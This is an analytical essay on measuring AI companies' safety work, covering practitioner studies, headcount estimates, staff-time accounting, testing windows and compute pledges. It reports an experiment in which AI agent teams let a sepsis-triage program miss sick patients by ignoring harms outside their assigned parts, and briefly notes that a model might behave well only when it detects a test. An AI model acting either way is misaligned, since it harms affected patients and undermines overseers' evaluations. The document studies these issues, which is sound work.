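Safety specialists depend on engineers for information. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people about hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could fail and who it could hurt. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering. One of them, a systems engineer, complained that other engineers might withhold details from a safety team they did not consider "technical enough".

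One company expected everyone to consider safety, but colleagues usually left a designer out of hazard discussions because the designer's title did not mention AI. A designer may know better than anyone how users will misunderstand a product.

Lack of time made both problems worse. Some interviewees said that established methods were too slow for teams that changed their software constantly, since a review could be out of date as soon as someone finished it. Another worry was legal, because a company that writes down a hazard may find it harder to claim later that it did not know about it.

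One company tried to solve the incentive problem by paying employees a bonus if they reported a possible failure and it later happened. This rewards people for looking for problems, but an engineer whose report led to a prompt repair might get nothing, because the repair would prevent the failure. A company would do better to pay for reports that lead to a useful change, though someone would then have to judge which changes were useful.

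Eight half-hour interviews are very little evidence, and the researchers called their findings preliminary. They had approached 37 people and suspected that some did not take part because talking about known risks could create legal liability. If so, the study may have missed the companies whose hazards are most awkward to discuss.

### Signs of change since 2023

These interviews are now several years old, and responsible AI work has since become more formal. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, responsible AI work usually depended on individual advocates who improvised. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe specialised jobs and established procedures. Some developers now routinely test for fairness. Some companies include documenting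 how a model behaves in employees' performance targets, so this work can count towards promotion.

The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Later studies may include more specialists simply because researchers can now search for people with "responsible AI" in their job titles. One study in the review avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they too said that companies had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Their answers are still reports of attitudes, and only three of the 161 studies in the review observed people in their normal work, while 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments.

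Deng and colleagues found that practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations, and that teams were still unsure who owned the documentation and struggled to keep it current when models changed quickly.

Smith and colleagues offer some of the few recent numbers. Besides their interviews, they surveyed 303 people in product roles who used generative AI at work or built it into products. About 80% said they had adopted at least one responsible AI practice, but more demanding practices were much less common.

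| Practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Considering and protecting data privacy | 46.9% |
| Taking responsible AI training | 42.6% |
| Asking about a model's data or limitations | 38.3% |
| Testing for bias | 30.0% |
| Auditing AI tools | 25.4% |
| Red-teaming | 14.2% |
| None | 19.8% |

Counting everyone who did any safety work would include four-fifths of the respondents, while counting only red-teamers would include one in seven. Neither figure applies to frontier companies. Only about half of the respondents described themselves as product managers, only a fifth worked in information technology, and some may have done no more with AI than use a chatbot.

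The survey is more useful for showing which factors were associated with each practice. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of red-teaming, after the researchers adjusted for company size and industry. If 5% of people without a policy did red-teaming, those odds would mean that about 43% of people with one did, making them nearly nine times as likely to do it, not 14.4 times. The difference is still large, but the policy may not have caused it, since a company that already cares about safety is likely both to write policies and to red-team its models.

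Clear incentives were associated with more auditing, bias testing and red-teaming, but had no statistically significant association with protecting privacy or making systems more transparent. This fits the interviews, in which product managers could take small precautions on their own but needed support from their superiors for anything that used other people's time or delayed a release. Not every company had such incentives yet, and one manager said that promotions were still closely tied to shipping products.

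### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Interviews can't easily show whether people drop safety tasks because of bad incentives or because of the division of labour itself, since real companies have both. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied the division of labour experimentally, using teams made up entirely of AI agents that could work with files and run commands. In the software experiments, a manager agent split a job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coder agents. All nine ran on the same version of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers compared the team's result with that of a single agent doing the whole job.

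In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases. The business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, when treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be:

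(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which to favour. The teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

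More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

The researchers then tried different ways of organising the teams, with a median of about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement. In one, the manager wrote down the safety requirements of the whole system before dividing the work. In another, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. The table shows the estimated gain in safety score over the ordinary team across all five models. The last column shows how much of the sepsis gain disappears once the analysis accounts for whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm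 and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Sepsis gain (points) | News gain (points) | Share of sepsis gain explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 | 62% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 | 74% |
| One agent doing everything | 24.1 | 12.4 | 84% |

The document and the lead worked best together. The lead alone did very well on sepsis but had no clear effect on the recommender, and the group chat's sepsis gain could be due to chance. In the sepsis job, the researchers also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This did not close the gap, which counts against the idea that safety can simply be everyone's job. Neither requiring coders to report concerns to the manager nor having agents review one another's work closed it.

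To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. Team members were less likely to run the finished program on real data and see that it was missing sick patients. When they did see it, they were less likely to try to fix it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for how people in a group may fail to act when each would have acted alone.

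The last column of the table shows a test of this explanation. On sepsis, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than a team, but only 3.9 points higher after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing, so those behaviours explain 84% of the difference. The document worked differently, apparently by making each agent more cautious within its own part. On the news recommender, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that result was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the percentages do not prove that the behaviours caused the gains.

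The agents' behaviour closely resembles what the interviews described. They left problems alone when those problems fell outside their assigned parts, even though they had no promotions to win and no managers to fear. Division of labour may therefore be enough by itself to cause a danger to be overlooked, which makes companies less likely to solve the problem just by rewarding safety work in promotion decisions.

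Still, this is weak evidence about people. Developers train language models to follow instructions closely, and a coder agent may stay within its task because of that training. A human engineer might hear about a problem at lunch and look into it. The models also learned from human writing, so their behavior could be an imitation of human teams rather than independent evidence of how teams work. The study used only Claude models and treated the single agent's choice as the right one.

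The safety lead also had far more authority than most of the specialists in the interviews. It was one of the coders, so it resembled an embedded specialist more than a separate department, but it could rewrite anybody's code. The study's closest equivalent to an independent safety function was an "ethics lead" in a set of consulting tasks, which sat outside the normal chain of command. With the older model Opus 4.1, teams with this lead wrote proposals that another model judged more ethical than a single agent's. Most of the newer models had smaller gaps to close.

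### Warnings before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers had known that the rubber seals in its booster rockets might fail in cold weather. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes how a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. The launch went ahead despite those warnings because of pressure at both NASA and its contractor.

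Engineers understood the danger of launching the space shuttle Challenger and warned about it, so getting more engineers to think about safety would not have been enough. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the launch found that the organisations involved had gradually come to accept signs of trouble as normal because earlier ones had done no visible harm, a process she called the "normalization of deviance".

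A dedicated department can fail in a similar way. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found in a test that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

Kroll and colleagues contrast these cases with research on organisations that operate dangerous systems with few accidents. Such organisations spread safety duties widely but make clear who is accountable for each decision. The safety document and safety lead did roughly the same for the AI agents. Kroll and colleagues add that a concern is more likely to prevent an accident if the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Otherwise, the person raising it has to win the argument again each time,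 usually under deadline pressure.

Appointing an official critic inside a company is not enough, because the critic also needs information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the result. In laboratory experiments on group decisions, a person assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when the others knew the dissent was only a procedure.

Security and privacy give software companies older examples to copy. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed admired the formal checks their companies already required in those fields. But earlier research found that security and privacy work also relied on individual champions within software teams, so a formal check may make a champion's work easier without replacing it.

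Kroll and colleagues chose the accident cases because each ended badly, so the cases can't show how often managers overrule a warning and nothing goes wrong. If that happens often, as it had with the shuttle's seals, each uneventful launch makes the next warning easier to dismiss.

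## Estimates of how many people work on safety

The interviews and accident cases include no numbers for the frontier companies, and most of those companies publish none. Outsiders have therefore searched the web for safety staff, asked the companies directly, or guessed the size of each team from its web pages and publications. The resulting figures vary widely, with those for OpenAI from 2025 and 2026 ranging from 15 to about 200 people.

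### The Glass.ai estimate

Olson (2026) reported in a March Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy. That was about 3.4% of the four companies' estimated total of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

After the companies declined to give Olson staff figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work them out from public sources. According to the full column, which Mint republished, Glass.ai crawled LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other pages to identify staff doing safety-related work. Such work included aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and making sure they do not send users into psychosis. The definition is fairly broad, since it includes security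 staff whom some researchers would leave out.

Glass.ai describes its usual process in *How our AI research capability works*. The client and the firm agree what to look for, and the software reads enough sources to produce a sample for the client to review. After the client comments, the software reads websites, social media and news in more depth, and automatic checks remove anomalies. The firm developed this process largely to find and classify companies, and its software reads the websites of about 40 million organisations. An employee is probably harder to classify than a company, because a company's website explains what the company does, while a LinkedIn profile may list only an employer and a job title. Glass.ai advertises "state-of-the-art precision" but gives no error rates.

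To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, Glass.ai counted anyone who might work on safety, including some people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff". Counting everyone with that title would have made the total much higher, so Glass.ai presumably looked for other signs, such as a project the person mentioned. It also counted safety "fellows" on temporary contracts and people who took part in bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws.

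Counting generously makes it harder to accuse Olson of choosing a method that would embarrass the companies, but it also makes the figure harder to interpret. It is reasonable to count a fellow who does safety research full time for several months, as long as the contract lasts. Someone who reports a flaw through a bug bounty doesn't belong in a count of full-time workers, because that person is usually not an employee and may have spent a weekend on it.

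OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. xAI did not respond. OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety, and a Google DeepMind spokeswoman said it had "an extensive team contributing to it across the company".

Anthropic objected that safety was part of the work of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", which is an argument for counting embedded work. It also said that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". The second objection is more serious because those are the people Glass.ai was trying to find. If Anthropic is right, the software missed many dedicated staff as well as the engineers who help them part of the time.

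Olson suggests that the companies' refusal to give numbers means safety might not be the priority they claim. The refusal could also have more innocent explanations, since staff figures can help competitors and critics can attack any number by attacking the definition behind it. A company could give its definition along with the number, but none of the four did so when Olson asked.

Olson also argues that a company's spending is the real test of its commitment. Headcount is only a rough measure of spending, and a worse measure of achievement. At DeepMind, a company of about 4,000 people, a core team of roughly a dozen did most of the work on protein folding that earned its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize. One person was the main author of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Olson cites both as small efforts that attract a lot of publicity, but they also show that a few people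 can achieve a lot.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

A more direct method is to ask the companies and tell them exactly whom to count. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) asks about teams "focused primarily on technical AI safety research", such as interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, and AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned. It asks for each team's name, mission and approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers. Companies should also distinguish immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research, and "count each individual only once, based on their primary team."

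This last instruction stops a company from counting the same researcher in two safety teams. It also makes the answer something between an FTE figure and a headcount. At the invented company of 1,000 people, the 60 engineers who spend a quarter of their time on safety would count as zero, because their primary team does something else. The answer would be at most 40, although the company does 55 FTE of safety work, and it would be lower if any of the 40 were lawyers or policy staff, because the question covers only technical staff.

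The Future of Life Institute has kept the question the same so that readers can compare answers over time, but few companies have given answers to compare. The institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025), a summary from that summer, reports that only three of seven companies had returned the survey. Five of nine returned it for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | Answer in 2025 | Answer in 2026 |
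|---|---|---|
| xAI | Three FTEs in one team and one in another | Did not return the survey |
| Zhipu, now called Z.ai | Confidential | "10+" |
| OpenAI | Multiple teams, no number | Two departments and eight subteams or projects, no number |
| Anthropic | No response in summer; named four teams in winter, no number | Same text as in winter |
| Meta | No response in summer | Named its teams, no number |
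| Google DeepMind | No response in summer | Blank |

xAI gave the most precise answer. Three "AI safety engineers" did long-term research as well as practical work on jailbreaks and classifiers, and one person worked on product safety. By 2026, after Musk had declared safety to be everyone's job, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI's failure to return the survey makes this hard to check.

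Z.ai's figure of "10+" could mean 11 people or 40. Its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention and classifiers, so it might not count as a research team under a strict definition. The institute accepts both research and product safety work under one question, and a company that took the word "research" literally would report fewer people than one that didn't.

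The blank under Google DeepMind is poor evidence that the company refused to give a number. DeepMind returned the survey in 2026 and may have skipped this question, as the institute allows. Its staffing answer may also have been lost in copying, since the published table contains at least one apparent copying error. In the row directly above, the same answer about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model appears under both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

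Only xAI and Z.ai gave figures, and both reported small teams. The companies knew that the institute would publish their answers and that its reviewers would use them for grading. A list of team names may look impressive, but readers can't use it to calculate the share of staff who work on safety. Whatever the other companies' reasons for not giving figures, an average of the published ones can't be used to estimate the size of the largest safety teams.

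Team names also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's 2026 answer named Heidecke as the head of Safety Systems and listed Preparedness among its subteams. The institute published that answer in July, the month Heidecke's departure became public and the reorganisation began. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. A later count of Preparedness staff could leave Scandinaro out, even though his new work is recognisably safety work.

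### The field growth analysis

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, includes estimates for companies in a count of the whole AI safety field, which also covers nonprofits, university groups and government bodies. The author estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022 the author had estimated 300 and 100.

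The technical figures were 40 FTEs for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 15 for OpenAI and 5 for Meta's alignment and safety group. xAI does not appear. The four companies had 90 of the roughly 600 technical FTEs, or about 15%. The author estimated 50 for the UK government's AI Security Institute, more than for any of the companies. A separate list of non-technical organisations added 10 governance FTEs each for OpenAI and DeepMind but did not include Anthropic, which certainly has policy staff.

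The author explained in replies to readers that they looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications, including who had worked on the publications, and then made "an intuitive guess". For the AI companies, they also read research agendas and estimated how many people the work would need. They tried to count only teams that worked full time on technical safety or interpretability. This method would undercount staff at companies that publish little and on teams that spend their time on unpublished classifiers.

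Several readers questioned the results. One thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed. Another was surprised that the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind were so low. The author agreed that these figures might be too low because both companies had been growing rapidly, and added that "there could be large numbers of staff who sometimes work on AI safety" whom the method would miss. The analysis therefore leaves out most embedded work, as the Future of Life Institute's question does, even though it reports results in FTEs.

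A third reader noticed that the estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 people in the 2022 version to over 100 in the new one. The reader suspected that the author kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and calculated that the 2025 figure might be too low by 50 to 100%. The author replied in the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that the new list included more organisations but that the model had also changed. The old model assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily, while the new one gives each organisation its 2025 staff for every year since its founding. Some of the increase for 2016 therefore comes from the change in model, and a correction of 50 to 100% is probably too large.

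This assumption also makes the post's growth rate useless for studying companies. The author calculated that technical safety FTEs had grown by 21% a year. But in the model, DeepMind has a constant 30 safety researchers from 2010 and Anthropic a constant 40 from 2021, and all the growth comes from new organisations. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that it had at most 30 people then, compared with about 50 in the model, and the author accepted that the early figures were too high.

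### OpenAI's figure in court

In spring 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Verge's live coverage of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, reported that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, many more than xAI or Z.ai had given in the survey. Kolter described teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, investigations, and model policy, which writes the rules for how OpenAI's models should behave. He said other teams had taken on some of the research of the dissolved Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams.

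Kolter's figure of 200 is about 13 times the 15 FTEs in the field growth analysis. Much of the gap is because the analysis leaves out investigators and people who write model policy. The two figures may also use different units, since it is unclear from coverage of his figure whether the 200 are full-time workers.

The comparison with Glass.ai is more revealing, because Glass.ai also used a broad definition. It probably found well under 200 people at OpenAI, since finding all 200 would leave only 54 of its 373 for Google DeepMind and xAI together. A reader of the field growth analysis put DeepMind's technical team alone at more than 40, and Glass.ai also looked for security staff, fellows and bug bounty participants. This somewhat supports the companies' complaint, at least for OpenAI.

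### How classification errors change a count

Software that sorts employees can mislabel someone as safety staff, such as a security engineer who guards the payroll system. It can also miss a safety researcher whose profile says only "member of technical staff". Precision is the share of people labelled as safety staff who actually are. Recall is the share of all safety staff that the software correctly labels.

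Both can be used to calculate the number of people whom the software labelled correctly:

Correctly labelled = number found × precision

Correctly labelled = true number × recall

Setting the two equal gives the correction:

True number = number found × precision ÷ recall

Suppose Glass.ai's precision was 0.8 and its recall was 0.5. About 298 of the 373 people it found would really be safety staff, and they would be half of the real total of about 597, or 5.4% of 11,000. The same values would raise Anthropic's count from 119 to about 190.

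These values are only illustrations, and others lead to very different results:

| Precision | Recall | True number | Share of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 249 | 2.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 373 | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 506 | 4.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 597 | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1,119 | 10.2% |

In the second row, the total is right only because two errors happen to cancel out. About 75 of the 373 people were wrongly included, and the software missed about 75 others. The total is too high only when precision is lower than recall. Searching broadly, as Glass.ai did, tends to raise recall and lower precision, which makes an overcount more likely. The companies are in effect claiming that recall was still lower than precision.

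Precision can be low even when the software rarely makes a mistake, because few employees work on safety. Suppose that 500 of the 11,000 employees work on safety and the software finds half of them, or 250. If it also wrongly labels 2% of the other 10,500 employees, it adds another 210 people. The resulting total of 460 is close to the true count of 500, but nearly half of the people on the list don't work on safety. Using the list to study what safety staff earn, or how long they stay, would give misleading results.

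Measuring precision is fairly easy. Glass.ai could choose 100 of the 373 people at random and find out what they do. To measure recall, it would have to look for safety staff among the roughly 10,600 employees whom the software did not label. If a random sample of 500 of them included 14 safety staff (2.8%), about 298 people would be missing from the count. With a precision of 0.8, recall would be 0.5, as in the first example. Because this estimate would be based on only 14 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 160 to 490 missing people, and the true total could be anywhere from about 460 to 790.

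Another check is to compare the result with an independent list. *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* describes how CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked with the firm Amplyfi to identify AI-related Chinese companies from web text, then tested the results against leading commercial databases. For safety staff, the obvious list would be the companies' own records, which they have not released. People who have published safety papers could serve as a substitute, but they are easier to find online than colleagues who never publish, so testing the software on them would overstate its recall.

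Errors can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose the software finds 100 safety staff at each of two companies, with a precision of 0.8 at both. If recall is 0.8 at the first company and 0.4 at the second, the first really has 100 safety staff and the second has 200. Recall could easily differ in this way, because Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company and its employees may be more likely to mention safety in their profiles than people doing the same job at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's count of 119 is therefore hard to compare with another company's, even when the same software produced both.

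### Which employees to include in the total

Glass.ai's estimate of 11,000 employees includes many people, such as salespeople, recruiters and accountants, who would not otherwise be doing safety research. If a quarter of the 11,000 had jobs like these, excluding them would raise the safety share from 3.4% to 4.5%. If only half of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, the 373 safety staff would make up 6.8% of that group, or 10.9% using the corrected figure of 597.

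Comparing the number of safety staff with all employees makes sense for measuring how much of its workforce a company devotes to safety. Comparing it with the number of researchers and engineers is better for measuring how the company divides its technical talent, provided that the safety count also excludes policy staff and lawyers. Including them only in the safety count would overstate the share of technical staff who work on safety.

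Company structure can also change the total headcount. Denain and Hutcheson point out that Google's existing sales organisation handles distribution for Gemini, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic hire their own salespeople. Suppose two companies each have 100 safety staff and 1,900 other employees outside sales. If one also employs 1,000 salespeople and a parent company sells the other's products, safety staff make up 3.3% of the first company and 5% of the second, even though both have the same number of people working on safety and the same number building models.

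Data labelling causes a similar problem. In March 2026 xAI had 27 open roles for human data work, which suggests it prefers to keep its labelling in-house. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had no dedicated labeller roles. If xAI employs its labellers and the others pay contractors, xAI's staff total is larger for the same work. Some labellers also test models for dangerous answers, so they could belong in the safety count.

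Leaving out sales staff would also be difficult, because many sales jobs now have technical titles. Denain and Hutcheson found that roles for helping customers adopt AI, such as "forward deployed engineer", grew in a year from 5% to 11% of open positions at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Someone who counted everyone with "engineer" in their title as technical staff would include many of these people.

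The safety count and the total should also cover the same kinds of people. Glass.ai's 373 includes bug bounty participants, who are presumably not in the 11,000, and fellows, some of whom may not be either. Olson does not say how many such people the 373 includes. If there were 40, leaving them out would lower the share from 3.4% to 3.0%.

Finally, the safety headcount and the total headcount should come from the same date. A reader of the field growth analysis cited a figure of about 3,000 OpenAI employees in 2025. Dividing the 200 safety staff in Kolter's testimony by that total gives 6.7%, but he testified in 2026 and OpenAI had been growing fast. If it had 5,000 employees by then, the share would have been 4%.

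## Counting hours and computing power

A headcount gives a full-time safety researcher the same weight as an engineer who fixes one dangerous fault a month. Counting hours would separate the two, but someone would have to find out how the engineer spent the month. Computing power is easier to record because the systems that allocate a company's chips already keep logs. Two much-quoted numbers about safety effort, OpenAI's promise of 20% and Anthropic's figure of 6%, also refer to computing power.

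### How to measure staff time

Governments have counted part-time research for decades. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, sets out the rules in its *Frascati Manual*. The 2015 edition defines a full-time equivalent as a ratio, usually taken over a calendar year:

FTE = hours actually spent on research and development ÷ hours conventionally worked

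Someone who normally spends 30% of their time on research counts as 0.3 FTE, and a full-time researcher who stays for six months counts as 0.5. Applying the same rule to safety work instead of research and development gave 15 FTE for the invented company's 60 part-time engineers.

The formula can mislead when people work long hours. Suppose the normal week is 40 hours and an engineer works 60, including 20 on safety. The engineer counts as 0.5 FTE on safety but spends only a third of their working time on it. A safety share therefore has to use the same kind of hours in the numerator and the denominator.

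The manual's definition of research is less useful here because it requires work to be novel and its outcome uncertain, among other criteria. A study of deception in models would qualify, but a routine run of an established evaluation or answering an alarm at night probably would not.

The formula also requires someone to know the hours. On a timesheet, employees assign their time to a list of projects, so the result depends on the list. If the list has a code for post-training and none for safety, an engineer who spends Tuesday reducing dangerous answers will record that day as post-training. Managers can estimate a whole team's time in a few minutes, but they may know what was planned better than what people did. Statisticians face the same choice with universities. Some countries ask academics how they divide their time between research and teaching, and others ask heads of department.

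Activity logs record code changes, reviews, messages and jobs run on the company's chips, without relying on anyone's memory. But they contain almost no trace of reading, or of an afternoon spent persuading a product manager to postpone a launch.

People are not very good at reporting their own hours. In *The overestimated workweek revisited* (2011), John Robinson and colleagues compared Americans' estimates of their working week with time diaries, in which people account for a day activity by activity. The estimates were about 5 to 10% too high on average, and people who claimed 75 hours or more overstated their week by roughly 25 hours. Some of the gap at the top may be statistical. The sociologist Jerry Jacobs argued in 1998 that a group chosen for very high answers will include many people who happened to err upwards, so any second measurement will look lower.

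Errors in total hours affect the estimated share of time spent on safety less than errors in how people divide those hours between safety and other work. If everyone overstates all their hours by 10%, the share does not change. But engineers who know that their employer values safety may remember an afternoon of ambiguous work as safety work, and diary studies of the general workforce cannot show how often that happens.

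If the 60 engineers at the hypothetical company report spending 25% of their time on safety work but actually spend 20%, the real total is 52 FTE, not 55. The dedicated team could cause a bigger error. If its 40 members each spend a fifth of their time on hiring, company meetings and administration, they supply 32 FTE, and the total is 47 even if the engineers' 25% is accurate.

### What an hour leaves out

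An hour of work can improve both safety and capability, as it did in the training of InstructGPT, and there is no correct way to divide that hour between the two. Suppose 10 of the invented company's 55 safety FTE went into work that served both. Counting those hours in full gives a safety share of 5.5%, counting half of them gives 5%, and leaving them out gives 4.5%. A company that changed its counting rule from one year to the next could therefore report a rise or fall in its safety share even if its work had stayed the same.

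Counting hours also treats everyone's time as equal. Someone who has spent five years attacking language models may find a flaw in a morning that a new graduate wouldn't find in a month. Weighting hours by salary would capture some of this difference, but salaries at AI companies also reflect what a rival would pay the same person to make models more capable.

Urgent work causes a different problem because it is unplanned. When OpenAI had to secure its training and testing environments in the summer of 2026, the engineering work delayed its research. A manager estimating hours in January would have counted that time as research. In a good log, it would have appeared under safety, and the company's safety effort would have appeared to rise in a year when more had gone wrong. An increase in safety hours can mean that a company is preventing more harm or that it has more problems to fix.

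### Time for testing before release

The hours testers work and the time they have with a model before its release are separate measures. Sixty testers with five days and ten testers with thirty days both supply 300 person-days. The smaller group can follow up a strange result, build a new test for it and try again, which the larger group may have no time to do.

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, by Cristina Criddle (Financial Times, April 2025), reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, which was then about to be released.

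OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation can make a known test faster, but it is less obvious that it speeds up the search for dangers nobody has thought of yet, which is the kind of discovery the GPT-4 tester described. METR also said that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release.

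Since then, the public evidence has mostly been about outcomes. In a July 2026 memo, Chen wrote of far shorter release cycles, which suggests continuing pressure on testing time. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after what L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) calls a poor showing in safety evaluations, so those tests did last long enough to find a serious fault. Outsiders still have no regular figures on how many days OpenAI or any other company spends testing each model.

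Anthropic also has commercial reasons to keep testing short. In a draft of its prospectus, the document a company writes for investors before selling shares to the public, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. When releases overlap, the same testers may have two models to examine at once. Anthropic also described a model's potential to know it is being tested as a "significant limitation" on safety assessment. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more days of testing would not by themselves solve that problem.

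### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). "Compute" means computing power.

The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That could have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, but not anything it bought later. OpenAI pledged the 20% to the problem rather than to the team alone. It described the team as its main bet in basic research and expected many other teams to contribute. People often remember the pledge as a promise to give the team a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

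Nor did the company explain how to spread the 20% over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quotes a source who said that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. The difference is large because OpenAI was growing so fast. Its data-centre capacity roughly tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry. At that rate, the promised amount would have shrunk quickly as a share of everything OpenAI had:

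| Reading of the pledge | Share of OpenAI's total, July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 2% a year at first, most of it in the fourth year | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

These figures depend on the assumption of steady growth, but they show that OpenAI could have kept its promise exactly as worded and, two years later, been using about 2% of its computing power on the problem.

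By most accounts OpenAI did not keep its promise. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team had a share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for more between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and OpenAI then rehired him, but one said the problem had existed from the beginning.

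The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew's summary, that the team got only around 1 to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Old chips do less work in an hour, so a team's share of chips can overstate its share of computing power.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. It could have argued that most of the computing power was due in the fourth year, so 1 or 2% was enough for the time being, and that work by other teams also counted. This defence would have been weak, because OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 people in May 2024, in the first of the four years. If a company can meet a pledge almost entirely in the final year, outsiders have nothing to check until then. A useful pledge would have fixed the total, the yearly amounts and the work that qualified.

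### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic has published figures rather than a promise like OpenAI's. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (17 September 2026) gives these figures and proposes that companies regularly report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate computing power.

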